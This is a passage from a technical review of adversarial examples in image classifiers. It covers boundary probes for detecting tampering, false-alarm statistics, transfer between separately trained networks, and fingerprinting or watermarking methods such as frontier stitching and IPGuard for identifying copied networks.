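Each processor gave the same result every time, so an owner who repeated the test on one machine would have found no instability. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) makes similar images with a modified form of PGD to identify the hardware behind a service. An owner looking for tampering wants to avoid such images.

Software can also affect a network's output. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small CIFAR-10 network on Raspberry Pi computers. Replacing only the software component that does the arithmetic changed the numerical output for all 1,000 test images, but none of the labels. On average, the outputs agreed in 15 of the 23 binary digits that record a number's precision. Ordinary images have margins far larger than such differences,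 but a probe very close to the boundary may not.

An 8-bit version of the same network gave identical outputs on every device and with both software components. Two larger 8-bit networks also gave identical outputs for 500 photographs each on two types of ARM processor. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra warn that this consistency does not extend to some Intel-type processors, which handle 8-bit arithmetic differently. An owner who releases an 8-bit network for ARM devices like these can reasonably treat one changed label as proof that the network has been altered.

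Otherwise the owner should first measure the repeat rate, the share of probes that keep their stored label when an unaltered copy runs on the devices and software in use. Discarding the unstable probes helps. If a share $q$ of the remaining labels still changes without any tampering, and the changes are independent, the chance of seeing at least $k$ changes among $n$ probes is

$$P(X \geq k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^j (1-q)^{n-j}.$$

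For 100 probes and an instability of 1%, this gives:

| Changed labels | Chance without tampering |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 63% |
| 5 or more | 0.34% |
| 9 or more | 0.00008% |

The probability of nine or more changes is therefore just under one in a million. Such a strict threshold makes sense for an owner with many devices. Checking 1,000 devices every day for a year means 365,000 checks, which would produce about 1,250 false alarms with a threshold of five and probably none with a threshold of nine.

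The strict threshold makes small alterations harder to detect. If tampering and instability together change 20% of the labels, 100 probes have a 99.9% chance of reaching the threshold of nine changes. That chance falls to 68% if 10% of the labels change, and to 6% if 5% change. If the labels were perfectly stable, a single change would be enough to show tampering, and 100 probes would detect the 5% case 99.4% of the time.

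The formula fails if many labels change together. A software update on a device could move the scores of all the probes at once, so an average instability of 1% might mean no changes on most devices and 30 on a few. The owner should measure instability separately on each type of device and look at the worst results as well as the average. Asking for each label several times and taking the most common answer reduces random errors but cannot remove a difference that a processor produces every time.

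If none of 100 independent probes changes label, the owner can be 95% confident that any alteration changes the labels of fewer than 3% of probes of that kind. An alteration could still change many labels on other kinds of input.

### Later methods

Researchers have since tried other ways of making sensitive probes. Most are still designed to produce inputs near a decision boundary, but they use more computation than FGSM.

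In an early alternative, *VerIDeep*, He, Zhang and Lee (2018) look for images on which small changes to the weights cause large changes in the network's outputs. They report detecting more than 99% of alterations with fewer than ten queries. But by the margin inequality, a large change in the scores changes the label only if the margin is small enough, and their method does not require images to be near the boundary, where the margin is small. It is therefore less suited to services that return only labels.

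*PublicCheck* (2022) uses a generative model, a network that produces images from a compact numerical code. It adjusts a real image's code until the label changes, so it doesn't need the classifier's gradients. Five of its probes detected every case of compression on four image collections. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (2023) makes the class probabilities as equal as possible and reports detecting modifications of only 0.0001 in magnitude.

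Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, place probes where several classes tie. Their method, IBSF, starts from a real image and takes repeated gradient steps to increase

$$-\sum_{k \in C} p_k \log p_k,$$

where $C$ contains the $K$ most probable classes. This sum is largest when those classes have equal probabilities.

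An input tied between more classes should be more likely to reveal an alteration. Suppose $K$ classes are tied and an alteration shifts their scores at random without favouring any of them. Each class is then equally likely to get the highest score, so the label changes with probability $1 - 1/K$. This is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten.

Bai and colleagues' proof is less convincing. They measure sensitivity by the cross-entropy between the old and new probabilities, and assume that the changes average out to zero. Their formula then reduces to the entropy of the original probabilities, which is the same whether or not anyone has altered the network.

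Their experiments provide better support. They altered networks for CIFAR-10, road signs and ImageNet in six ways, ten times each, and counted any changed label as a detection. One of the hardest alterations to detect was a targeted attack, which changes the network as little as possible while making it mislabel a chosen image. On CIFAR-10, a single probe detected this attack 35.7% of the time with two tied classes and 65.2% of the time with ten. Five probes detected every alteration on all three image collections once enough classes were tied.

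In *SDBF*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) also favor steep parts of the boundary, where the network's outputs should be more sensitive to tampering. Their method makes the leading scores both nearly equal and as large as possible.

Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, compared these methods under the same conditions. They used three architectures and three image collections, and altered each of the nine resulting networks 30 times, which gave 270 altered networks. The table shows the share of probes that changed label:

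| Alteration | IBSF | SDBF | *PublicCheck* | He and colleagues' method | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 15.5% | 21.4% | 2.5% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Targeted attack | 13.2% | 19.0% | 5.6% | 18.9% | 0.9% |
| Backdoor | 76.3% | 79.4% | 49.8% | 30.6% | 6.4% |
| Flipping up to five bits | 47.2% | 48.0% | 25.7% | 0.03% | 2.3% |
| Quantisation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 51.7% | 18.8% | 21.1% |
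| Setting small weights to zero | 61.4% | 62.0% | 40.8% | 9.7% | 11.6% |
| Average | 45.8% | 49.4% | 29.4% | 13.0% | 7.1% |

IBSF and SDBF probes changed label more than six times as often as ordinary images, which is good evidence that probes near the boundary help on networks much larger than the MNIST classifiers. A fifth method, MiSentry, averaged 20.8%. It optimises its probes against a collection of altered networks and does not aim for a boundary.

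The method of He and colleagues did worse than ordinary images on four of the six alterations. This doesn't show that the 2018 result was wrong, because Hoque and colleagues adapted the published code and used different networks and alterations. The finding is consistent with the objection that sensitive scores are not enough when only the label is visible.

Detection rates differ widely between alterations, which the averages don't show. For 99% detection, the probe-count formula gives 4 IBSF probes or 70 ordinary images for a backdoor, and 33 IBSF probes or 534 ordinary images for a targeted attack. These counts are optimistic, because they use rates averaged over different networks, and a single network's rate may be much lower.

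Quantisation changed the labels of most IBSF and SDBF probes and of about a fifth of the ordinary images. An owner who compresses a network before releasing it therefore needs to store the labels given by the compressed version, because labels from the original would make every unaltered copy of the release look altered.

Neither Bai, He and colleagues nor Hoque and colleagues tested single-step FGSM. After bisection, an FGSM image also lies close to a boundary, usually between two classes, so the IBSF results with two tied classes are probably the closest guide to how it would perform. FGSM's main advantage is speed. For comparison, on one graphics card, IBSF took 3.9 seconds to make a probe for an ImageNet network, *PublicCheck* took 17 and He and colleagues' method took 141.

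All these methods depend on keeping the probes secret. Bai, He and colleagues simulated an attacker who has 1,000 IBSF probes and trains the altered network to give them their original labels. Those probes eventually detected nothing, while a fresh set made from other images lost only about a tenth of its detection rate. An owner can recover from a leak by making new probes. But secrecy may not be enough against a dishonest provider, because Hoque and colleagues found that providers can often recognise probes they have never seen and answer them with a saved copy of the original network.

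## Why do separately trained networks often fail on the same inputs?

An FGSM image made on one network often fools other networks, including ones that somebody else trained from scratch. Researchers call this transfer. It makes copies harder to recognise, since two networks may fail on the same image either because one is a copy of the other or because both learned the same task.

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, define transfer one image at a time. Let $S$ be the reference network, $T$ the compared network, and $x'$ an adversarial example made from $x$ on $S$. The example transfers if

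$$S(x') \neq S(x) \quad \text{and} \quad T(x') \neq T(x).$$

Targeted transfer also requires both networks to give $x'$ the same new label, $T(x') = S(x')$.

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made for one network that also fool another, and it depends on which images are counted. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, count only images that both networks label correctly before the step and that fool the first network after it. Without this filter, the count also includes images that the second network already mislabels before the step and images on which the attack fails to fool the first network.

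### Why the direction matters

Goodfellow and colleagues tested transfer between their ordinary maxout network and the adversarially trained one, using FGSM images of MNIST digits:

| Images made on | Error of the ordinary network | Error of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| Adversarially trained network | 40.9% | 17.9% |

Both networks had error rates of about 1% on unchanged digits, so the FGSM step caused nearly all of these errors. The adversarially trained network made slightly more errors on the other network's images than on its own, which is a mild sign of gradient masking.

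The two transfer figures, 19.6% and 40.9%, differ because the networks have different gradients and different margins. Take two classes again, and suppose that both networks are linear and give an image the same label. Write $h_S$ and $h_T$ for the gradients of their margins and $m_T$ for the compared network's margin. A step of size $\varepsilon$ made on $S$ lowers the margin of $T$ by $\varepsilon \sum_i h_{T,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(h_{S,i})$. If that sum is positive, $T$ changes its label at

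$$\varepsilon^*_{S \to T} = \frac{m_T}{\sum_i h_{T,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(h_{S,i})}.$$

Swapping the two networks changes both the margin and the sum. Suppose $S$ has a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 on each of 784 pixels, while $T$ uses only 196 of those pixels, with weights four times as large and the same signs. Suppose also that both networks have a margin of 2 on each image. Along the FGSM direction of $S$, both networks change label at a step of 2 / 78.4 = 0.0255. The FGSM direction of $T$ does not change the other 588 pixels, so $T$ still changes label at 0.0255 but $S$ changes only at 2 / 19.6 = 0.102. With a step of 0.05, every such image made on $S$ transfers to $T$, but none made on $T$ transfers to $S$.

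A low transfer rate in one direction can mean that the compared network is hard to fool rather than that its boundary is very different. Testing the other direction helps distinguish these cases but requires white-box access to both networks. An owner who gets only labels from the compared network can test only one direction.

The same asymmetry appears in much larger networks. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, made adversarial versions of 2,000 ImageNet photographs on eight networks and ran them on sixteen larger ones, half of each group adversarially trained. They used an iterated attack with a limit of 16/255 per pixel. The table gives the average accuracy of the networks under attack, so a lower figure means more transfer:

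| Images made on | Accuracy of ordinary networks | Accuracy of adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.58% | 13.16% |

The figures within a column are easiest to compare, because they come from testing the same networks on different images. In both columns, images made on adversarially trained networks caused more errors. Comparisons across columns are less reliable, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unchanged photographs, which may account for part of the 13.16%.

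*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers a reason for the strong transfer between adversarially trained networks. It compared which parts of an image each classifier is sensitive to. These regions were similar across adversarially trained networks, even those with different architectures, while the similarity was close to zero for all other pairs. Two adversarially trained networks may therefore fail together more often than two ordinary ones, even if neither is a copy of the other.

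### How far apart are two networks' boundaries?

Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between networks' boundaries directly. From an image $x$, they found a classifier $f$'s crossing distance along a direction $d$, using the Euclidean norm. They call this the minimum distance, $\mathrm{MinDist}_d(f, x)$. The inter-boundary distance compares two classifiers along the same direction:

$$\mathrm{InterDist}_d(f_1, f_2, x) = \left|\mathrm{MinDist}_d(f_1, x) - \mathrm{MinDist}_d(f_2, x)\right|.$$

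They used three kinds of direction:

- The legitimate direction points to the nearest test image of another class.
- The adversarial direction points to an adversarial example made on $f_1$, usually with the Euclidean version of FGSM.
- The random direction points to a random input that $f_1$ labels differently from $x$.

Tramèr and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine (another classifier with no hidden layer) and a fully connected neural network on MNIST, and again on DREBIN, a collection of harmless and malicious Android apps. For most classifier pairs and directions, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the input was to the first one. With logistic regression on MNIST, the boundary in the legitimate direction was at a distance of about 4 from the image but less than 1 from the other classifiers' boundaries.

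The support vector machine was an exception, because the inter-boundary distances were much larger when it supplied the adversarial direction. Tramèr and colleagues think this is because their version trains a separate classifier for each class, which changes the problem the attack solves.

In comparisons of pairs of neural networks on MNIST, the first network's decision boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction. The second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first one's, or 0.63 if the second network was adversarially trained. Even if the second boundary is further out, the total distances are 1.96 and 2.27, while the adversarial step had a length of 5 (about 0.18 per pixel). Most such steps are therefore long enough to cross both boundaries.

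These are averages, so the gap for an individual image may be much larger. The absolute value also doesn't show which boundary is nearer. If the compared network's boundary is nearer, an image that fools the reference network has already crossed it. If it is further away, the image fools both networks only when the step goes far enough past the reference network's boundary.

A shared failure under a large step is weak evidence that two networks are the same. Suppose the reference network and an exact copy both change label at a step of 1.64, and a separately trained network changes at 1.96. A step of 5 fools all three, but a step of 1.8 fools only the first two. These crossing distances also show how far apart the boundaries are. An owner who sees only labels can still measure a crossing distance by bisection, using images along the line of the step. Eight queries narrow a range of 5 to about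 0.02, if the label changes only once within it.

Another experiment by Tramèr and colleagues suggests that smaller steps are better at telling networks apart. They tried an attack that searches only the region around an image where the network is exactly linear, which can find smaller changes than a gradient step. Only 17% of its adversarial examples transferred between two fully connected MNIST networks, compared with 95% for the Euclidean version of FGSM.

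Overshooting also increases the number of directions that change the label. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the rise in loss from a full step along the gradient is enough to change the label. Then, to first order, up to $1/\alpha^2$ steps of the same length, all at right angles to each other, can each change it. If a quarter of the rise is enough, there are up to 16 such directions. Using steps of length 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions per image on one fully connected network, and 25 of them also fooled a deeper one. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. Two convolutional networks shared far fewer directions. Of the 15 that fooled the first, only about 2 also fooled the second.

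Images from one such region may all transfer for the same reason, so here too an owner needs many different seeds.

### Shared features

Some changes fool many classifiers because they follow a pattern in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues showed this without using any network to make the images. They averaged all the MNIST 3s and all the 7s, and moved each digit towards the other class along the line between the two averages. With a step of length 4, people could still read the digits easily, but the classifiers made many mistakes:

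| Classifier | Accuracy on unchanged digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Their explanation is that an accurate classifier for this task has to respond to the difference between the averages. Every linear or quadratic classifier they found that did not respond to it had low accuracy. Shared failures on such images show that two networks learned from similar data, which an owner probably knew already.

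Goodfellow and colleagues used their linear account of adversarial examples to explain why the examples transfer between networks. They suggested that networks trained on the same data all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from that data, and so often make the same mistakes. To test this, they ran a maxout network's adversarial examples on a softmax classifier with no hidden layer and on a radial basis function network, which is much less linear. When both models in a comparison were wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time.

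The gap between 84.6% and 54.3% supports the linear account, but the lower figure also shows a weakness in the test. Some digits, such as 4 and 9, are easy to confuse, so two classifiers may predict the same wrong class without resembling any particular linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the radial basis function network predicted the same class as the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time, and concluded that the network's behaviour has a strong linear component. They also acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain all the shared mistakes.

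Ilyas and colleagues offered a more general explanation. They argued that networks rely on patterns that really do predict the class but that a tiny change to the image can alter, so a second network that learned the same patterns will make the same mistake. They tested this by making adversarial examples, labelling each one with the wrong class it was aimed at, and training a new network on these apparently mislabelled images. The new network did much better than chance on ordinary test images, so the changes must have contained information about the wrong class.

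Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated that experiment with the same result in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, but they argue that some adversarial examples have another cause. They call these examples adversarial bugs and attribute them to flaws specific to one network's weights. To identify bugs, they trained four more networks with the same recipe from different random starts and averaged the four networks' outputs. An example is a bug if the adversarial step barely changes this average. If the step changes the average by as much as the average differs between ordinary images of the two classes, it has altered features that all the networks use.

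On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, many of the examples made with small steps came from bugs specific to that network, while larger steps mostly altered features that other networks share. A copy would inherit the bugs and a separately trained network would mostly lack them, so they help to tell the two apart. This is another reason to keep steps small.

This reasoning is somewhat circular, because Crawford and colleagues use transfer to decide which examples involve shared features. Their second test is more independent. They applied the same kinds of random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to the images as they had during training. Ordinary PGD examples with a perturbation limit of 16/255 kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples deliberately made hard to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the original label. The two kinds of example therefore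 differ in more than their transfer rates.

Separately trained networks may also fail on the same inputs because they arrange their features in the same way. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* tested this in toy networks with superposition, where features overlap. When correlations in the data led the networks to arrange their features in the same way, 98% of attacks transferred. The rate fell to 33% when the features were correlated only in pairs and to 5% when they were uncorrelated. The best attack depends on the angles between features, so rotating the whole arrangement changes the weights but not the attack. It is unclear how far this explains transfer between practical networks, where nobody controls the correlations.

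### A case where transfer fails

If shared features cause transfer, networks that learn different features should not fail on the same inputs. Tramèr and colleagues built an example of this from the MNIST 3s and 7s. Before they changed the data, adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic classifier more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels at the centre of every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s.

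The product of the two pixels now predicts the class perfectly. A quadratic classifier can compute that product, but a linear classifier can't, so the linear one ignores the two pixels and keeps using the shape of the digit. Both remained easy to fool, the linear one with ordinary gradient steps and the quadratic one by reversing the sign of the two central pixels, but neither change fooled the other classifier. An attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both.

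The example is artificial, and its two classifiers are simpler than deep networks. But it shows that two classifiers can both be accurate on the same data, and both be vulnerable, without sharing their adversarial examples. So a low transfer rate does not mean that the compared network is secure. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) similarly warns that little transfer between networks that detect faked images may mean only that the two networks are a poor match.

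### Transfer as a measure of similarity

If similar networks fail together more often, one can try to use the transfer rate as a measure of similarity. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, do this with a score called Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT). For networks $A$ and $B$, let $X_{AB}$ be the images that both label correctly. For each image $x$ with correct label $y$, make one adversarial example on each network, $x_A$ and $x_B$. Then

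$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \log \max\left\{ \varepsilon_s,\; \frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|} \sum_{x \in X_{AB}} \Big( \mathbb{1}[A(x_B) \neq y] + \mathbb{1}[B(x_A) \neq y] \Big) \right\}.$$

Each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the expression after the comma is the average of the two error rates, as a percentage. The small constant $\varepsilon_s$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If every example fools both networks, SAT is $\log 100$, or about 4.6.

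Hwang and colleagues applied the score to 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%. They made the examples from 5,000 images, using PGD with 50 steps and a limit of 8/255. They also compared networks that had the same architecture, either ResNet-50 or ViT-S (a small vision transformer), but differed in how they were trained. Undoing the logarithm gives approximate transfer rates, shown in brackets:

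| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average across the 69 architectures was 2.73, or about 15%, so architecture mattered more than any other factor varied. But the first row matters most for recognising copies, because it shows that two networks that share only a recipe already fail together on roughly two thirds of these images. A transfer rate of 65% would therefore not suggest that one was a copy of the other.

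SAT also misses asymmetry because it averages the transfer rates in the two directions. Rates of 40.9% and 19.6% give a score of 3.41, the same as 30.25% in both directions. The score also depends on how far the attack moves the input. Hwang and colleagues point out that an ideal attack would stop just past the boundary, so that a failure to transfer would reveal any gap between the two networks' boundaries. PGD doesn't normally stop there. On eight of the networks, SAT scores from PGD and AutoAttack had a correlation of 0.98, but both attacks use the same kind of limit, so this doesn't show that an attack ending nearer the boundary would rank the networks the same way.

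To test whether the score is useful, Hwang and colleagues combined the networks in pairs by averaging their outputs. Pairs with lower SAT scores tended to gain more accuracy. The correlation across all 2,346 pairs was −0.32, so SAT accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the gain. They report a p-value close to zero, but each network appears in 68 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the evidence is weaker than that p-value implies. The result concerns whether two networks make different mistakes on ordinary images, and it does not show that SAT can identify a copy.

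Hwang and colleagues also object to Tramèr and colleagues' way of measuring boundary distances. They found the search slow and unstable on ImageNet networks. On the eight networks where they could compare the methods, only SAT was strongly related to the gain from combining networks. This is a good reason to prefer SAT for ranking many different architectures. But an owner looking for a copy only needs to know whether two crossing distances match on particular images.

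In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) tested whether the similarity of two networks predicts how well attacks transfer between them. They compared 20 convolutional networks using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks' layers respond to the same inputs. They then used FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and other attacks to measure how often adversarial examples made for one network fooled another. They found no consistent relationship between CKA and this transfer rate with any of four kinds of correlation coefficient.

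They also trained a decision tree to predict transfer from the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. Compared with always guessing the average, its squared error was more than twice as large for ordinary FGSM and 69% lower for targeted FGSM. Predictions for the black-box and Carlini-Wagner attacks were much better, with up to 96% within one percentage point of the actual rate. But the success rates of those attacks hardly varied (their standard deviation was about 3 percentage points). The number of layers also nearly identifies a network, so the tree may have learned each network's usual rate instead of a link between similarity and transfer.

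Some of the study's figures are hard to reconcile. Attacks succeeded about 87% of the time on the networks they were made on, but most kinds of attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on other networks. For untargeted PGD, the text gives transfer rates from 75% to 92% across networks, but the results table gives an average of 46%. Even if the figures were consistent, the lack of correlation would not show that similar boundaries are irrelevant to transfer, because CKA compares the networks' internal representations rather than their boundaries. The CKA scores also ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, and no network was compared with a copy of itself.

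### The retraining baseline

A transfer rate means little without a baseline from independently trained networks. The best way to measure that baseline is to train more networks the same way as the reference network, changing only the random initialization, and test them on the same images.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST with different random seeds and combined them into one classifier. The classifier misclassified 87.9% of FGSM images made using just one of the twelve networks, with a step of 0.25. This figure is not a pure baseline for separately trained networks because the classifier includes the network used to make the images, though that network is only one of twelve. At this step size, a separately trained network normally has a high error rate on images made using another network.

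Katzir and Elovici got a very different result with examples close to the boundary. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 MNIST images, using a white-box version of HopSkipJump, an attack that moves along the reference network's boundary. They tested these on 100 networks that differed from the reference network only in their random starting weights. On average, an example fooled 8% of the networks, and only 2% gave it the same wrong label as the reference network. On CIFAR-10, with the larger VGG-19 architecture, the figures were 36% and 23%.

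The two MNIST results come from different networks and attacks, so the step size may not explain the whole difference between 87.9% and 8%. Still, the baseline can vary widely. If a compared network fails on 80% of the examples, that is unremarkable against a baseline of 87.9% but very unusual against one of 8%.

The baseline also depends on the seed images. In the MNIST experiment, the share of networks fooled had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all the examples but only 0.02 among examples made from the same seed image. A few seeds produced examples that fooled most of the networks, but examples from most seeds fooled hardly any. An owner should therefore run the same probes on the retrained networks as on the compared network, rather than rely on a published transfer rate for the same architecture.

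A different reference network can change the result too. Katzir and Elovici made matching sets of CIFAR-10 examples on two reference networks that differed only in their random initialization. The two sets gave the same outcome 80% of the time, mainly because many examples fooled none of the 100 networks. Among the rest, the outcomes matched only 27% of the time.

Another of their experiments suggests that a high transfer rate is not a reliable sign of similarity. They tested the MNIST examples on random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees and have little in common with a convolutional network. On average, an example fooled 74% of the forests, compared with 8% of the retrained networks. Judged by transfer rate alone, the forests would seem far more similar to the reference network than the retrained networks would, even though the retrained networks share its architecture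 and training data. The forests may just be easier to fool. Testing them on randomly altered copies of the seeds would help to check this, because a fragile classifier should fail on many of those too.

Suppose an owner trains 19 networks in this way and the compared network has a higher transfer rate than all of them. If it were another independent run of the same recipe, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would have a 1 in 20 chance of coming first. With 99 retrained networks, the chance would be 1 in 100. Training that many large networks may cost too much, but even a few give an idea of the normal range of transfer rates.

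This calculation assumes that an independent network would have used the same recipe. Networks with other architectures make a poor baseline because their transfer rates are usually lower. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, the average transfer rate was about 15% across architectures but nearly 70% between separately trained networks of the same architecture. With a baseline of 15%, almost any independently trained network that shared the reference network's architecture and training data would look like a copy.

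Shared pretraining can cause the same mistake. Many developers fine-tune a public network, already trained on a large collection of images, for their own task. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* found that shared pretraining was strongly associated with transfer, especially under a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Under another attack, a shared architecture mattered more. If the reference network began as a public network, the baseline should therefore include other networks fine-tuned from the same starting point, and the owner should test them with the same attack.

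## Can inputs near the boundary identify a copied network?

Probes whose labels change when a network is altered even slightly are good for detecting tampering but not for finding stolen copies, because thieves often fine-tune or compress the networks they steal. A fingerprint (a set of probes stored with the reference network's labels) needs probes that keep their labels through those changes. It also needs many of those probes to get different labels from independently trained networks, or the owner will accuse people who copied nothing.

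By the margin inequality, a probe meets the first requirement if its margin is more than twice the largest change in any score. The second requirement limits the margin, because a probe far past the reference network's boundary has probably crossed the boundaries of independent networks too.

The linear score over 784 pixels shows the trade-off. Take the image with a margin of 2, a copy whose score is 0.2 higher, and an independent network that changes label at a step of 0.04 in the same direction:

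| Step size | Reference network | Altered copy | Independent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | B (score −0.04) | A | A |
| 0.032 | B (score −0.51) | B | A |
| 0.25 | B (score −17.6) | B | B |

At the smallest step, the copy no longer matches the original, so the input is useful for detecting tampering but is a bad fingerprint. At the largest step, both the copy and the independent network match the original. Only the middle step separates the two. In practice, the owner doesn't know how much a thief will change the scores or where other networks' boundaries lie, so the owner has to find the right distance by experiment.

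### Frontier stitching

One early method used FGSM to add an ownership watermark to a network. A fingerprint, by contrast, leaves the network as it is. Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, proceed as follows:

1. Take an FGSM step from each of a set of correctly labelled images.
2. Keep equal numbers of images that the network now mislabels ("true adversaries") and images that it still labels correctly ("false adversaries").
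3. Train the network further until it gives all of them their original, correct labels.

The training pushes the boundary past the true adversaries, while the false adversaries limit how far it moves elsewhere. The images and their correct labels form a secret key. The *TamperNN* probes easily detected this watermarking.

To test a suspect network, the owner sends the key and counts the errors. Le Merrer and colleagues assume that an unmarked network gets each image right with probability 1/2, because the image lies near a boundary between two classes. The chance that such a network makes at most $\theta$ errors on $n$ images is then

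$$2^{-n}\sum_{z=0}^{\theta}\binom{n}{z}.$$

For 100 images, this probability is 4.4% for 41 or fewer errors and 6.7% for 42 or fewer, so fewer than 42 errors counts as evidence of copying at the 5% level. For 20 images, the suspect network must make fewer than 6 errors.

The figure of 1/2 is doubtful because the key's labels are the correct ones, and an ordinary network can usually classify a barely changed digit correctly. Le Merrer and colleagues tested keys of 100 images on retrained, unmarked MNIST networks. Some of these networks passed as marked copies when $\varepsilon$ was 0.025 or 0.1, but none did when it was 0.5. Transfer helps distinguish the networks, because a large FGSM step makes unmarked networks misclassify images that the marked network has learned to label correctly.

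An adversarially trained network could therefore pass the test without being a copy. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one that mislabelled only about a fifth of the FGSM images made on another network. That rate would give about 20 errors in 100, far below the limit of 42, although a key is not a random sample of such images.

Adding the mark costs some accuracy. A key of 100 images cost the fully connected MNIST network 0.8% on average and the recurrent one almost nothing. Le Merrer and colleagues then tried to remove the mark, and disregarded any attempt that left the accuracy below 95%. These were some of the results with 100-image keys:

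| Attempt to remove the mark | Network | Key images lost | Mark detected | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 75% of weights to zero | Convolutional | 3.6 | 100% | 98.3% |
| Setting 50% of weights to zero | Recurrent | 59.9 | 0% | 98.7% |
| Compressing the weight matrices by 75% | Fully connected | 48.4 | 7.7% | 95.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 new FGSM images | Convolutional | 17.8 | 100% | 98.3% |
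| Fine-tuning on 1,000 new FGSM images | Recurrent | 37.4 | 88.4% | 98.9% |

The mark survived most attempts to remove it, but a thief could erase it from the recurrent network by deleting half the weights, with almost no loss of accuracy. Without the key, the thief can't confirm that the mark is gone, and Le Merrer and colleagues think this would discourage many attempts.

### IPGuard

A fingerprint avoids the loss of accuracy and also works for networks that are already in use. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *IPGuard*, make each probe from an image that the reference network labels $i$. They choose another class $j$ and adjust the pixels by gradient descent to minimise

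$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_i - z_j + k\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\max_{t \neq i,j} z_t - z_i\Big),$$

where $z$ stands for the raw scores. The first term reaches zero when class $j$ leads class $i$ by at least $k$. The second reaches zero when no third class scores higher than $i$. The finished probe therefore has label $j$, runner-up $i$ and a margin of at least $k$. By the margin inequality, a copy keeps the label if none of its scores has moved by as much as $k/2$. The search stops as soon as both terms are zero, so a larger $k$ puts the probe further past the boundary.

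Unlike the Carlini-Wagner attack, IPGuard doesn't look for the smallest change to the image. On CIFAR-100, its changes had an average Euclidean norm of 1.29, about twice Carlini-Wagner's 0.64, and it needed only a few iterations for most probes.

The owner sends 100 probes to the suspect network and computes the matching rate, the share of probes that get the stored label. The matching rate equals one minus the disagreement rate on the probes. A rate at or above a threshold counts as a sign of copying.

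Cao and colleagues fingerprinted one network for each of three image collections: a ResNet20 for CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet for CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and a ResNet50 for ImageNet. They altered each network in six ways:

- fine-tuning the last layer, or all layers
- resetting the last layer and then retraining it alone, or together with the rest
- removing the smallest weights, or whole filters (groups of weights that detect one pattern), and then retraining

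They removed more and more weights or filters until accuracy dropped by over 3 percentage points, and kept the versions made before that point. This gave 15 altered copies for CIFAR-10, 14 for CIFAR-100 and 10 for ImageNet.

For each of the two smaller collections, they also trained 80 independent classifiers. Fifty had the reference network's architecture but a different random start, 20 had other architectures, and 10 were random forests. For ImageNet, they used ten public networks with other architectures.

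To compare methods without fixing a threshold, they let the threshold $\tau$ run from 0 to 1. Robustness $R(\tau)$ is the share of altered copies that the threshold catches, and uniqueness $U(\tau)$ is the share of independent networks that it clears. Their score, ARUC, is

$$\int_0^1 \min\{R(\tau), U(\tau)\}\,d\tau.$$

A high ARUC means that a wide range of thresholds would work. The table gives the extreme matching rates on CIFAR-10 and the ARUC for all three collections:

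| Method | Lowest rate, altered copies | Highest rate, independent networks | ARUC, CIFAR-10 | ARUC, CIFAR-100 | ARUC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74% | 78% | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Iterated FGSM | 9% | 3% | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 70% | 7% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| IPGuard | 71% | 9% | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

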